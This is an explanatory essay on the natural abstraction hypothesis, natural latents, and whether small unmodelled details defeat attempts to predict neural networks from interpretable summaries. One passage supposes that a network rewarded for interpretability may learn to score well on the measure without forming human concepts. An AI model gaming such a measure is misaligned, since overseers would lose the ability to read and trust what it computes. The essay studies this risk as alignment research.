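# The natural abstraction hypothesis and the objection from small unmodelled details

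## What the natural abstraction hypothesis says

The natural abstraction hypothesis is a proposal about why short descriptions of complicated things work, and why different minds might arrive at the same ones. It comes from research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, but its simplest example comes from physics. A litre of air at room temperature holds about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. Describing it completely would take three numbers for each molecule's position and three for its velocity, more than 10²³ numbers. An engineer who wants to know how hard the air pushes on a piston needs only its pressure, volume and temperature. The force is the pressure times the piston's area, and the ideal gas law, *PV = NkT* (where *N* is the number of molecules and *k* a constant), gives the pressure after the piston moves or the gas warms. If the piston halves the volume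 while the temperature stays the same, the pressure doubles, whatever the individual molecules are doing.

The list of positions and velocities is a low-level description, which tracks every part of the system. Pressure and temperature are summaries, or high-level variables, that one could compute from the low-level description and that keep far less information. Solid objects can be summarized in the same way. John Wentworth, the independent researcher behind the hypothesis, gave the example of a water bottle in a 2022 interview about his work on AXRP (episode 15). The bottle contains roughly a mole of particles (6 × 10²³), but six numbers give its position and orientation, and a movable lid adds at most six more.

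### The claims inside the hypothesis

Wentworth put the hypothesis forward in 2021 as three claims. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits in a summary much smaller than the system itself. The second, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the concepts people already use, such as "tree" or "car". The third, convergence, is that a wide variety of minds, artificial as well as human, will learn approximately the same summaries. Wentworth expected experiments to settle the first two claims and hoped to prove theorems about the third.

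"Far away" has a loose meaning here. *What is the natural abstractions hypothesis*, AISafety.info's introduction for general readers, includes physical, conceptual or causal separation, and scales the distance to the system, such as a few centimetres from a fly or thousands of kilometres from the sun. *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of Wentworth's work by Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), illustrates why distance should matter with a mouse running from a cat. The mouse can use the cat's position and direction, which have lasting effects, but not the motion of each hair, because noise swamps the hairs' effects before they reach the mouse in any form it could predict. Wentworth has a theorem about how detail disappears with distance. Most of what any animal or machine mind cares about lies at some distance from most of what influences it, so minds with quite different goals still need much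 of the same information.

Chan, Lang and Jenner thought the usual statement of the hypothesis mixed two claims, so they separated them. Their *universality hypothesis* is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. Their *redundant information hypothesis* is a mathematical account of those abstractions as functions of information that a system carries in many places at once. In a turning gear, for example, the rotation speed of the whole gear can be calculated from any small patch by averaging the velocities of its atoms and allowing for the patch's distance from the axle. The velocity of one particular atom can't be calculated from a distant patch.

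Each hypothesis divides into narrower claims. Chan, Lang and Jenner list four under universality: most cognitive systems draw on the same small stock of information; the abstractions in that stock are roughly discrete; a general-purpose mind can learn any of them; and both humans and machine-learning models do use them. Discreteness is the least obvious of these. A mind could in principle track some mixture *aω + bT* of the gear's rotation speed *ω* and its temperature *T*, and varying *a* and *b* would give an endless family of slightly different concepts. The claim is that minds settle on *ω* and on *T* instead, so one mind can indicate a concept roughly and another will know which concept it means.

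The redundant information hypothesis also has four parts. The central claim is that natural abstractions are functions of redundant information. The others are that precise definitions can capture this redundancy, that most information in our universe is not redundant, and that this is because of local interactions, noise and chaos. Wentworth told the reviewers that he was less sure of the precise definitions than of most of the rest. He has since worked on another version of them, and *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves results that still hold when there are small errors in the conditions.

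The hypothesis's claims are unevenly supported. Hardly anyone disputes that the universe permits some good summaries, and Chan, Lang and Jenner treat this as background. But in 2023 they found no theorem that implied any form of universality, and none showing that the abstractions are discrete or that the redundant information is small. They think belief in most of the key claims should rest on examples and experiments.

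### Losing information and choosing what to keep

The word "natural" covers two questions with separate answers: how much information a summary loses, and whether different minds choose the same summary.

Abstractions normally lose some information. Chan, Lang and Jenner describe a computer at several levels: electrons moving through a chip, then voltages at certain points, then an idealised circuit of logical operations. The voltages predict what the computer will do almost as well as the electrons would, with far fewer variables. They add that nearly all abstractions leak to some extent, and that good ones leak rarely. The ideal gas law leaks when a gas is so compressed that the attraction between its molecules, and the space they take up, begin to matter. How much a summary loses also depends on the question. For example, temperature is nearly all one needs to know about the heat of a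 gas, but it barely helps to predict where one molecule will be a second from now.

Two minds can summarise the same system differently even when neither summary loses information. One physicist might describe two particles of equal mass on a line by their two positions, and another by their centre of mass and the signed distance from one to the other. Either pair of numbers determines the other, so both physicists have all the information, but they think in different variables. On the AXRP podcast, Wentworth gave a more extreme example, a system that encrypts its input, works on the encrypted version and decrypts the answer. Such a system can behave optimally even though its internal computation looks like noise. Wentworth and Lorell connect this difficulty with the philosopher W. V. Quine, who popularised the point that models with radically different internal structures can make exactly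 the same predictions.

Agreement does not guarantee accuracy. If every student in a class learns the ideal gas law and applies it to a gas close to liquefying, they will all be wrong by the same amount.

The hypothesis has a stronger and a weaker version, which differ in how closely the abstractions of humans and AI systems should agree. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, an earlier overview, takes this distinction from John Maxwell, who had commented on Wentworth's proposal. In the stronger "unique" version, humans and AI systems should converge on one definitive abstraction for a given thing. In the weaker "useful" version, there should be few enough good abstractions that an AI system with a wide range of concepts would probably include ours among them.

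### Why it matters for reading neural networks

A neural network turns its input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by weights fixed during training, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums (a common one replaces every negative sum with zero), and passes the new list to the next layer. In symbols, a layer turns the list *h* into *f(Wh + b)*, where *W* and *b* hold the weights and *f* is the nonlinear function. The numbers in these lists are the network's activations, and a full record of them is its low-level description, as the positions and velocities are for the gas. Anyone who has the weights can calculate every activation exactly, but a large network produces far too many for a person to make sense of one by one.

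Interpretability is the field that tries to understand a neural network's activations. Its basic object of study is the representation, a pattern of activity that carries information about something. Researchers often model a representation as a direction in activation space, which has one axis for each number in a layer's list of activations. If the activations shift along a certain direction whenever a text is about trees, and only then, that direction is a candidate for the network's representation of trees.

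The hypothesis offers some hope for interpreting neural networks. A network that learns to predict the world has to pick up the information that matters at a distance. If abstractability holds, there is not much of that information, and if human-compatibility holds, people already have words for it. Wentworth told AXRP that he therefore expects that, with the right mathematics, one could find representations of natural abstractions inside a network. People could then read what the network is computing and predict what it will do, even in untested situations. AISafety.info makes the stronger claim that if superintelligent systems reliably used approximately human concepts, there would be no fundamental barrier to interpreting them.

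If the hypothesis is false, networks may be hard to interpret, and trying to fix this through training may cause further problems. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* considers rewarding a network during training for being interpretable. A small reward may be enough if human concepts are natural. If they are not, the reward pushes the network away from the concepts that work best for it, and the network may learn to score well on the interpretability measure without forming human concepts at all.

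The hopeful argument has a gap even if networks do pick up the right information. Most of the theory concerns how much information one thing carries about another, and Chan, Lang and Jenner object that this leaves out the form of that information. Cryptographers use functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to undo. If such a function is one-to-one, its output contains all the information in its input but is useless to anyone who wants the input back. A network's activations could in principle contain everything about trees in a form that nobody can read.

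Prediction requires rules that connect representations, as well as the ability to read them. A causal model supplies these rules. It consists of a set of variables and an account of how each depends on others and what changes if someone sets one by hand. In a causal model of the gas, temperature and volume determine the pressure, and pressure determines the force on the piston, so the model predicts how much harder the gas pushes when heated. Similarly, if a network can name the currency a traveller needs in Lyon, a causal model might have it work out the country from the city and then the currency from the country. An experimenter can test this model by replacing the network's representation of France with its representation of Japan, which should change the answer from euros to yen. Chan, Lang and Jenner think that tracing causes in this way is also how researchers find out what a representation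 means. Wentworth is less impressed with current practice and sees matching structures inside the network to structures in the world as the main problem.

Such a model rarely accounts for every number. When researchers describe a layer's activations *a* using the representations they have identified, they get an approximation *â* and an error term *e*, so that *a = â + e*. In the Lyon example, *â* might be the typical pattern for France. The error term would hold everything else in the activations, such as traces of the rest of the sentence or a slight mismatch between this instance of the pattern and the typical one. For the gas, it would include faint currents that the pressure and temperature leave out. "Error" here means a shortfall in the description, not a mistake by the network. The next layer receives all of *a*, so the network may still use *e* to good effect.

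### The objection from small unmodelled details

The objection has no standard statement, but it starts from the premise that every summary of a real system leaves some error, however small. A network computes its output in many steps, each of which combines many representations from earlier steps. A causal model built from summaries of these representations leaves out the errors. But each step in the network acts on the full activations, so the omitted details change its result, and some steps amplify the change. These changes can accumulate until the network's output differs from the causal model's prediction. A person could therefore correctly identify every representation in a network, and know how each one affects the next, and still fail to predict what the network will do.

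This is different from the more familiar complaint that minds do not share concepts, which is about which summaries a mind will choose. That complaint usually starts from cases of disagreement. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* cites Kaj Sotala's example of traditional Polynesian navigators and modern sailors, who find each other's concepts very hard to follow. *Abstractions are not Natural* has a thought experiment about two artificial systems with identical goals and the same freedom to explore, one with a colour camera and the other with a black-and-white one. Only the first ends up with an abstraction for "blue". The essay concedes that this would probably not count against the hypothesis, since the difference obviously comes from what each system can observe.

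The objection from small details does not depend on how that dispute is resolved. Even if both systems have colour cameras, both acquire the concept "blue", and a researcher finds it in each of them, each will still have activations that "blue" and its neighbouring concepts do not account for, so the objection's premises still apply. Conversely, an alien mind might have concepts that no human has, and yet a causal model in those concepts could leave out so little that it predicted the mind's behaviour almost perfectly. People would then need a translation of the concepts, which would be a bigger problem than the model's small errors.

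## How low-level detail drops out of a good summary

The objection from small details would be weak if every system were as easy to summarise as a gas. Researchers have described several mechanisms that make omitted detail harmless, but each depends on assumptions that only some systems meet.

### Averaging

Suppose a summary is the average of *N* parts, each fluctuating around the same mean with standard deviation *σ*, the typical size of a fluctuation. If the parts fluctuate independently, some will be high while others are low, so the fluctuations will partly cancel. The variances (squared standard deviations) of independent quantities add, so the sum of the parts has variance *Nσ²* and standard deviation *σ*√*N*. Dividing by *N* gives the average a standard deviation of *σ*/√*N*.

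If each part's fluctuations are as large as its mean, an average over 100 parts will typically be off by 1/√100, or 10%. For 10²² parts, about the number of molecules in 0.4 litres of air, the figure is 10⁻¹¹, a fluctuation too small for any ordinary pressure gauge to detect.

Averaging over time helps in the same way. Wentworth described on AXRP how the bacterium *E. coli* finds sugar. The cell is so small that its measurements of the sugar gradient are extremely noisy, so it tracks the concentration as it swims. It keeps going while the trend is upwards, and when the trend turns downwards it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. This is enough to bring the bacteria in a tray to a sugar cube fairly quickly.

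The calculation depends heavily on the parts being independent. If every pair of parts has correlation *ρ*, the variance of the average is *σ²*[*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*N*], and adding more parts shrinks only the second term. With a correlation of only 0.01, an average over 10²² parts still fluctuates √0.01, or 10%, as much as a single part does, which is no better than an average over 100 independent parts. Insurers have this problem with floods. House fires are mostly independent, so a company with a million policies can predict next year's fire claims quite well, but one flood can damage thousands of its houses at once.

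The usual remedy is to add the shared cause to the summary. Wind makes the molecules in a region of air move together, so meteorologists record wind velocity along with temperature and pressure. The molecules' remaining motions are then nearly independent. Short-range correlations affect the average less. If molecules moved in independent clumps of 100, 10²² molecules would average like 10²⁰ independent parts, and the error would be 10⁻¹⁰ instead of 10⁻¹¹.

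Averaging also requires that no single part dominates. The average wealth of a hundred randomly chosen people jumps if one of them is a billionaire.

### Loss with distance

In the game of Telephone, people stand in a line and whisper a message from one to the next, and it usually comes out garbled. Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* uses the game as a model of how information travels through the physical world. Call the original message *M₀* and the message after *n* whispers *Mₙ*. Each player hears only the previous whisper, so *Mₙ₊₁* depends on the earlier messages only through *Mₙ*, which makes the sequence a Markov chain. Wentworth's theorem is that, in the limit of a very long chain, the only information about *M₀* that survives is carried by a quantity that stays the same from one message to the next. For example, players might scramble all the words but still pass on the length of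 the message.

The proof starts from mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing *Mₙ* reduces one's uncertainty about *M₀*. Passing a message on cannot add information about the original, so this number never rises along the chain. Because it also can't fall below zero, it must approach a limit, which means that steps far down the chain lose almost no information about *M₀*.

It remains to work out what a step with no loss looks like. Leon Lang did this for variables with finitely many values in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*. If *Mₙ₊₁* carries as much information about *M₀* as *Mₙ* does, then someone who knows either message learns nothing more about *M₀* from the other. The probabilities they should assign to the possible originals are therefore the same in both cases:

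*P*(*M₀* | *Mₙ*) = *P*(*M₀* | *Mₙ₊₁*).

This set of probabilities is the conserved quantity in the theorem, and calculating it from either message alone gives the same result.

Physical influences act locally, so they have to pass through whatever lies in between. If someone tries to measure a toaster's temperature from across the room, each layer of air passes information about the temperature to the next. The air gets cooler with distance, but predictably, so one can correct for that. Small air currents are unpredictable, so they lose information. In a sealed box of gas, information can be treated as passing from the state of all the molecules at one moment to their state at the next. The information that survives is then the energy, the number of molecules and the volume.

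The theorem assumes very little beyond a Markov chain, so its conclusion is weak. If every player whispers perfectly, the whole message survives, so the theorem holds even without compression. Chan, Lang and Jenner stress this in an appendix to their review, *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions*. The surviving quantity is just the set of probabilities above, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is small or easy to interpret. Wentworth had called the claim that distant information fits in a small summary "basically proven", but has since agreed that this was too strong.

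A reader's comment under *The Telephone Theorem* raised a different problem, that the theorem doesn't show that a single summary of the toaster could be used to predict things arbitrarily far away. The theorem is about summarising ever more distant layers of air to infer the state of a fixed toaster.

The surviving quantity also doesn't have to be exactly constant at any step. Wentworth's example is a string. Someone cuts two new pieces to match its length and throws the original away, then cuts two pieces to match each of those, and so on. Every cut adds an independent error with standard deviation *σ*, so after 100 generations any one string is off by about 10*σ*. The average length of a generation is much more reliable, because each generation has twice as many strings as the last. The new errors add *σ²*/2 to the variance of the average in the first generation, *σ²*/4 in the second, and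 so on, for a total that never exceeds *σ²*. The average therefore stays within about *σ* of the original length in every generation, although it keeps changing slightly. Wentworth suspects that all quantities conserved only in the limit involve averages of this kind.

A limit theorem also does not determine how much information survives in a chain of ordinary length. Suppose the message is a single yes or no, each equally likely, and each player reverses it by mistake 1% of the time. After *n* players the answer is right with probability (1 + 0.98ⁿ)/2. That is 91% after ten players, when 0.56 of the original bit remains, and 57% after a hundred, when about 0.013 remains. The theorem requires anything not conserved to be lost in the limit, and the answer is. But the tenth player still has a very useful message, even though no conserved quantity carries it.

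Most abstractions that people care about resemble the message at the tenth player, because they contain information that survives only over a limited distance. *Natural Abstractions* notes that a gear's rotation speed matters to someone a few feet away, but that noise would have drowned out this information in another galaxy. Chan, Lang and Jenner therefore suggest looking for plateaus, which are stretches of a chain over which the information hardly falls. The objection also concerns finite computations, so the amount of information lost at each step and the number of steps both matter.

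### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) illustrates this with a butterfly in Argentina whose flapping wings could cause a tornado in Texas three weeks later. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ that doubles at every step passes 1 at the thirty-fourth step, since 2³⁴ is about 1.7 × 10¹⁰. If the quantity is of order 1, the prediction is then useless. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely adds only ten steps.

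Wentworth explains the growth with frictionless billiard balls spaced evenly along a line. If a player's aim is off by a small angle *Δθ*, the first ball misses the centre of the second by roughly *LΔθ*, where *L* is the spacing. The second ball then leaves at an angle of roughly (*L*/2*R*)*Δθ*, where *R* is the radius of a ball, and each later collision multiplies the error by the same factor. If the balls are ten diameters apart, the error grows about tenfold each time, so an aim accurate to 10⁻¹⁰ radians is useless after about ten collisions.

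The collisions preserve all the information, since someone who knew the final state exactly could run the motion backwards. But the future depends on digits of the starting state that nobody measured. For example, if each step doubles a number and drops its whole part, every binary digit moves one place to the left. After 34 steps, the first digit after the point is the one that began in the thirty-fifth place, so an observer who measured only the first 33 digits knows nothing about it.

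Wentworth builds an argument for abstraction from this. Any observer with even slight uncertainty about the balls will eventually know almost nothing about where they are, and the same goes for molecules in a box. A cleverer observer has the same problem. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) concludes more generally that no amount of intelligence would make some predictions reliable. But the collisions conserve energy, so an error in the initial estimate of the energy stays the same size. The number of molecules and the volume of the box don't change either. These three quantities determine the temperature and pressure of the gas, so different minds trying to predict its distant future have the same few quantities to work with.

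The argument assumes that observers don't know the exact state, which is true of a gas but not of a neural network whose weights and activations are recorded. It also assumes that they want to predict far enough ahead for the errors to grow. The planets' orbits are chaotic, but errors grow so slowly that astronomers can predict the orbits for millions of years. Finally, the argument assumes that there are few conserved quantities. If a system of 10²² particles had almost 10²² of them, a summary would hardly be shorter than the full description. Wentworth regards their number as an empirical question.

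Chaos supports the objection as well as the hypothesis. A model that tracks the billiard table's energy will still work after an hour, but one that tracks the balls' positions and velocities can fail within a dozen collisions, even if it starts with a nearly perfect description of every ball. Both models use sensible, human-compatible concepts, so a variable can be a natural way to describe a system now and still be unsuitable for predicting it many steps later.

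A growing error isn't always harmful, however. If a biologist's count of 1,000 bacteria is off by 10 and the population doubles every hour, after ten hours the estimate is off by 10,240. But the population is then about a million, so the error is still 1%.

### Insensitivity to parameters

Averaging, distance and chaos remove details of a system's state, such as the positions of its molecules. Details of the rules that govern the system can also stop mattering. *Invariance before structure* (2026) calls the first process state-space compression and the second parameter-space compression. In parameter-space compression, large-scale behaviour depends on only a few combinations of the microscopic parameters, so systems with quite different parts can share one large-scale description.

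Physicists study this with the renormalization group. They replace a detailed description with a coarser one, for example by merging small blocks of a material into single units, and calculate which parameters the coarser description needs to give the same large-scale behaviour. Then they repeat the procedure. Parameter values that stay the same under this procedure are called fixed points. A small departure *u* from a fixed point becomes *bʸu* when the length scale grows by a factor *b*, where the exponent *y* depends on the combination of parameters involved. Ten doublings of scale shrink the departure about a millionfold if *y* is −2 and magnify it about a thousandfold if *y* is 1. Physicists call combinations with negative exponents irrelevant and those with positive exponents relevant.

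Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, measured this loss of sensitivity directly. They used the Fisher information matrix, *g*, which gives the statistical distance between a model's predictions before and after a small change *δθ* in its parameters:

*ds*² = Σ *g*_μν *δθ*_μ *δθ*_ν.

The matrix's eigenvectors are combinations of parameters, and each eigenvalue measures how strongly the predictions respond to a change in the corresponding combination. Combinations with large eigenvalues are called "stiff", and those with small eigenvalues "sloppy". If one combination's eigenvalue is 10¹⁰ times smaller than another's, an experimenter would need 10¹⁰ times as much data to infer it, and it matters 10⁵ times less for the system's behaviour.

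Their simplest model is a row of sites with particles hopping between them. Seven parameters give the probabilities that a particle stays put or moves one, two or three sites to either side in one time step. All the particles start at the same site, and the observer sees how many are at each site later on. After one step, the density at each site directly reveals one parameter, so all seven eigenvalues are equal. After a few more steps they spread over many orders of magnitude. At late times, when there is no drift, the formula that Machta and colleagues derived gives these trends for the four stiffest combinations:

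| What the combination changes | Eigenvalue grows or shrinks as | Effect of waiting 100 times longer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total number of particles | *t*^(3/2) | 1,000 times larger |
| Average drift to one side | *t*^(1/2) | 10 times larger |
| Rate of spreading (diffusion) | *t*^(−1/2) | 10 times smaller |
| Lopsidedness of the spread (skew) | *t*^(−3/2) | 1,000 times smaller |

The remaining combinations fade even faster, which is why the standard diffusion equation has only three terms, one each for particle creation, drift and spreading. Knowing the bond angle of a water molecule would be almost no help in predicting how a drop of ink spreads through the water, and vice versa. Averaging partly explains this, since a particle's position is the sum of many independent hops.

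The researchers' other model shows that details can drop out even when averaging fails. The Ising model represents a magnet as a grid of spins that point up or down and influence their neighbours. At its critical temperature, where the magnetism is about to disappear, patches of aligned spins form at every size, so the fluctuations no longer average out. The team gave a 64 × 64 grid thirteen parameters, one for an external magnetic field and the rest for couplings between nearby spins, and calculated what an observer could learn about them from fewer and fewer of the spins. Sensitivity to most combinations of the parameters shrank steadily, but sensitivity to two hardly changed: the distance from the critical temperature and the strength of the field. The same large-scale statistics describe a liquid about to become indistinguishable from its vapour, although its microscopic components are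 completely different.

Both results assume that the observer views the system at a much larger scale than that of its parts, in time for the hopping particles and in space for the spins. At the microscopic scale, neither model is sloppy. *Information topology identifies emergent model classes* (2014) adds that physicists can usually carry out the systematic zooming procedure only for systems with special symmetries, such as looking statistically the same at every magnification. The Fisher matrix also describes only the effects of small changes in the parameters. A parameter that hardly matters near its present value may matter a great deal when set to zero.

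Sloppiness nevertheless appears well beyond physics. According to *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015), this research grew out of the practical problem of fitting parameters to data. Machta and colleagues' examples include a model of signalling inside cells and a neural network, both with eigenvalues spread over many orders of magnitude. The network example is encouraging for anyone hoping to describe networks simply, but it concerns the weights. Many different settings of the weights could give nearly the same outputs while the activations on a particular input still had no short summary.

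### Systems that fail the assumptions

Medium-sized systems are often the hardest to summarise. They have too many parts for anyone to follow each one, but too few for fluctuations to average away, and the parts often interact in such specific ways that they can't be interchanged. For example, one of the chains in the human protein haemoglobin has 146 amino acids. Replacing a single one hardly changes the chain's average properties, but it causes sickle-cell disease, because the altered molecules stick together when they are short of oxygen. The effects spread from the molecule to the blood cell and then to the patient, so they don't fade with distance.

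Other systems amplify small signals because evolution or an engineer shaped them to. A transistor can use a small current to control one about a hundred times larger. Two transistors in a row can turn a change of a millionth of an amp into one of a hundredth of an amp, and they amplify unwanted fluctuations along with the signal.

Some switches in living cells depend on very few molecules. In *E. coli*, a repressor protein attached to the DNA keeps the genes for digesting lactose mostly off. A cell has only about ten copies of this repressor, and a random count that averages ten typically varies by 1/√10, or 32%. If the repressor stays off the DNA long enough, the cell makes a transporter that brings in more lactose, which helps keep the repressor off. Under some conditions, genetically identical cells in the same surroundings can end up in different states because of the random movement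 of one molecule.

A system that amplifies small details can still have a good summary. A computer chip may contain billions of transistors, but its voltages summarise it well because each logic gate pushes its output towards one of two levels, removing small variations in its input. The lactose switch also tends to settle into one of two states, and a biologist who knows which one can predict much of what the cell will do next. A summary of the cell has to include that state, even though it may have depended on a single molecule.

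## Natural latents: a summary that tolerates small errors

Temperature works as a summary of a gas for two reasons. Two well-separated portions of gas in a sealed box have almost nothing in common except their temperature, and either portion alone is enough to measure it. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both properties a natural latent. A latent is a variable that is not directly observed but that a model uses to explain observations. Wentworth's earlier theorems, such as the Telephone Theorem, describe what happens in a limit. The definition of a natural latent allows small errors, which Wentworth and Lorell considered a major piece missing from the earlier work.

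### Two agents with different hidden variables

Suppose Alice and Bob each build a probabilistic model of the same two things, *X₁* and *X₂*, such as the detailed states of two portions of gas. Both have learned all they can, so they assign the same probability to every combination of *X₁* and *X₂*. But Alice may explain the observations with a hidden variable *A*, and Bob with a different one, *B*. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure, without knowing anything else about Bob's model, that *A* is a function of *B*, so that anyone who knows the value of *B* can work out the value of *A*.

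Bob's variable has to do some explaining, or there would be no hope of this. Wentworth and Lorell therefore require each agent's variable to account for everything that *X₁* and *X₂* have to do with each other. They call this condition mediation. In symbols, *X₁* and *X₂* are independent once *B* is known:

*P*(*X₁*, *X₂* | *B*) = *P*(*X₁* | *B*) *P*(*X₂* | *B*).

For example, a run of sixes from a loaded die makes another six more likely, but only because it is evidence about how the die is loaded. Someone who already knows the bias learns nothing about the next roll from the previous ones.

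The other condition, redundancy, is that each observation alone determines the variable. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of its photograph, because any one patch shows the colour.

A natural latent has to satisfy both conditions, and a variable can easily meet one without the other. A full description of the bicycle mediates between the patches, but nobody could reconstruct it from one patch. The number 7 is redundant, since one can trivially get it from any patch, but it doesn't mediate between them.

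### Why natural latents translate

The main theorem is that any variable that mediates between *X₁* and *X₂* determines any variable that is redundant across them. The proof is short when there are no errors. Suppose that *B* mediates, *A* is redundant, and the value of *B* is fixed. *X₁* and *X₂* are then independent, so anything calculated from *X₁* is independent of anything calculated from *X₂*. But *A* can be calculated from either, and the answers always agree. This makes *A* independent of itself, which is possible only if *A* is constant once *B* is fixed, so *B* determines *A*.

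Bob's variable mediates by assumption. If Alice's variable is a natural latent, it is redundant, so Bob's variable determines it. If both variables are natural latents, each determines the other, and they differ only in their labels, like Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob can use any variable that mediates, including *X₁* itself, because once he knows *X₁*, it has no remaining variation that could correlate with *X₂*. He can use *X₂* for the same reason. The guarantee requires Alice's variable to be a function of Bob's in both cases, so it must be determined by *X₁* alone and by *X₂* alone, which is redundancy.

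The guarantee holds in only one direction. Bob may track a great deal that Alice doesn't, and she may be unable to calculate his variable from hers. The guarantee also requires Alice and Bob to divide the world into the same *X₁* and *X₂* and to make the same predictions about them. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that minds will tend to use natural latents, though they don't prove that any particular mind will. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, which should suit a mind with limited capacity to pass on information. It is also the largest redundant variable, which should suit a mind that can't rely on any single observation.

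### Measuring the errors

Real variables satisfy these conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. They use two quantities from information theory. The conditional entropy of *Y* given *X* is the average uncertainty about *Y* that remains for someone who knows *X*:

*H*(*Y* | *X*) = −Σ *P*(*x*, *y*) log₂ *P*(*y* | *x*).

It is zero if *X* determines *Y*, and one bit if *Y* is a fair coin flip unrelated to *X*. The KL divergence measures the cost of using a distribution *Q* in place of the true distribution *P*:

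*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log₂ [*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)].

For example, if a fair coin is modelled as landing heads 60% of the time, the divergence is 0.029 bits per flip. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

The mediation error, *ε*_med, is the KL divergence between the true distribution and one in which *X₁* and *X₂* are exactly independent given the hidden variable. As *A visual guide to natural latents* explains, one can also express the condition as mutual information, in this case the information that *X₁* and *X₂* still carry about each other once the hidden variable is known. The redundancy error, *ε*_red, is the conditional entropy of the hidden variable given *X₁* or given *X₂*, whichever is larger. The approximate theorem is then

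*H*(*A* | *B*) ≤ *ε*_med + 2*ε*_red,

where *ε*_med belongs to Bob's variable and *ε*_red to Alice's. If his error is 0.01 bits and hers is 0.02, at most 0.05 bits of uncertainty about her variable remain for someone who knows his. Small errors in the conditions therefore produce only a small error in the translation. The bound gets worse as the number of observations grows, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend pooling them. A thousand rolls of a die work better as two batches of 500 than as a thousand separate observations.

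In the worked example, Carol flips a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, so the median shows which side came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The coin's bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first batch's median is approximately redundant, because the second batch usually has the same median.

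The batches are likely to disagree only if the coin is nearly fair. A thousand flips measure the bias to within roughly 1/√1000, or 0.03, and about 6% of the possible biases are that close to one half. In those cases the uncertainty about the median is up to one bit, so the average uncertainty should be about 0.06 bits. Wentworth and Lorell's exact calculation gives 0.058. Their theorem then implies that someone who knows the bias has at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, of uncertainty about the median. The first batch determines its own median with no error, so only one of the two redundancy errors counts and the bound can be tightened to 0.058, which they leave as an exercise. The actual uncertainty is about 0.041 bits.

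The median is still a poor natural latent, because it doesn't mediate between the two batches. The batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for less than one bit. Someone who knows only that both batches were mostly heads would learn a lot about the second from hearing that the first had 900 heads.

### When natural latents exist

An exact natural latent requires that some function of *X₁* always equals some function of *X₂*, and that the two observations are independent once that common value is known. A reader gave an example in a comment on the work of Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, who have studied the theory's proofs. If two strings of random bits have identical first halves and unrelated second halves, the shared first half is an exact natural latent.

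In a gas the conditions hold approximately. Each sizeable portion gives almost the same estimate of the temperature, and chaos makes the remaining details of distant portions nearly independent. Similarly, Wentworth and Lorell expect that when one part of a system almost certainly stays the same for some length of time and another becomes thoroughly mixed, the part that stays the same is an approximate natural latent between the system's earlier and later states. This doesn't require an infinite limit, so it could apply to the plateaus that Chan, Lang and Jenner were interested in.

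Information that fades gradually is harder to summarise. In the yes-or-no version of Telephone, for instance, the tenth player's message shares 0.56 bits with the original. One candidate for a natural latent is a constant, which is perfectly redundant but leaves all 0.56 bits unexplained. Another is a copy of the original message, which mediates perfectly, but anyone who hears only the tenth player has 0.44 bits of uncertainty about it. No other function of the two messages has a total error below 0.44 bits, which is large for a message that originally contained only one bit.

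Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen (2026), in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, point out that a constant or a copy of one observation is always available as a candidate latent. The constant is a good natural latent when two observations are almost independent, and the copy is a good one when they almost determine each other. The difficult cases are in between, where the observations are related but share no clean common part. The theorem is little help in those cases, even though the tenth player's message is still right 91% of the time.

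### What a small error guarantees

A discrete variable with low conditional entropy can be guessed correctly with high probability, which a footnote in the earlier post *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* had left in doubt. By a standard inequality, the best guess is wrong with probability at most half the conditional entropy in bits. For Carol's medians, this limit is 2.9%, and her two batches disagree about 1.8% of the time.

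However, these are averages over all the coins she might have. If her coin is exactly fair, the batches disagree about half the time. An error can be small on average but large in a few cases.

Rare events make this a serious problem. Suppose a factory keeps one record of a machine for the morning and another for the afternoon. Both show which of eight equally common settings the machine was on that day, and whether a fault light was on. The light is on all day on one day in 1,000, whatever the setting, and the records have nothing else in common. A yes-or-no event with probability *p* has an entropy of

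−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

which for *p* = 0.001 is about 0.011 bits. The setting carries three bits. A summary that records the setting and ignores the fault is perfectly redundant and has a mediation error of 0.011 bits, less than 0.4% of what the records share and about a fifth of the redundancy error in Carol's example. But an engineer who predicted the afternoon from this summary would put the chance of a fault at 0.1% even if the light had been on all morning.

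The translation theorem holds here too. If Alice's variable includes both the setting and the fault, it is an exact natural latent. If Bob's includes only the setting, the theorem guarantees that it lacks at most 0.011 bits of the information in Alice's, but the missing information is everything her variable contains about the fault.

Requiring a smaller error only moves the problem to rarer events, since an event that happens once in a million cases carries about 0.00002 bits. Another standard result, Pinsker's inequality, uses the KL divergence to limit how far off the probability of any event can be. For 0.011 bits the limit is about six percentage points, which is useful for an event with a probability of 50% but not for one with a probability of 0.1%.

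The error also depends on how common the event is. If the machine wears out and the light is on every other day, the same summary has an error of one bit, nearly ninety times as large. So an error measured under one set of conditions doesn't apply to another. Adding the fault to the summary makes it exact, but when the fault is rare, a search for the summary with the lowest error would gain almost nothing by including it.

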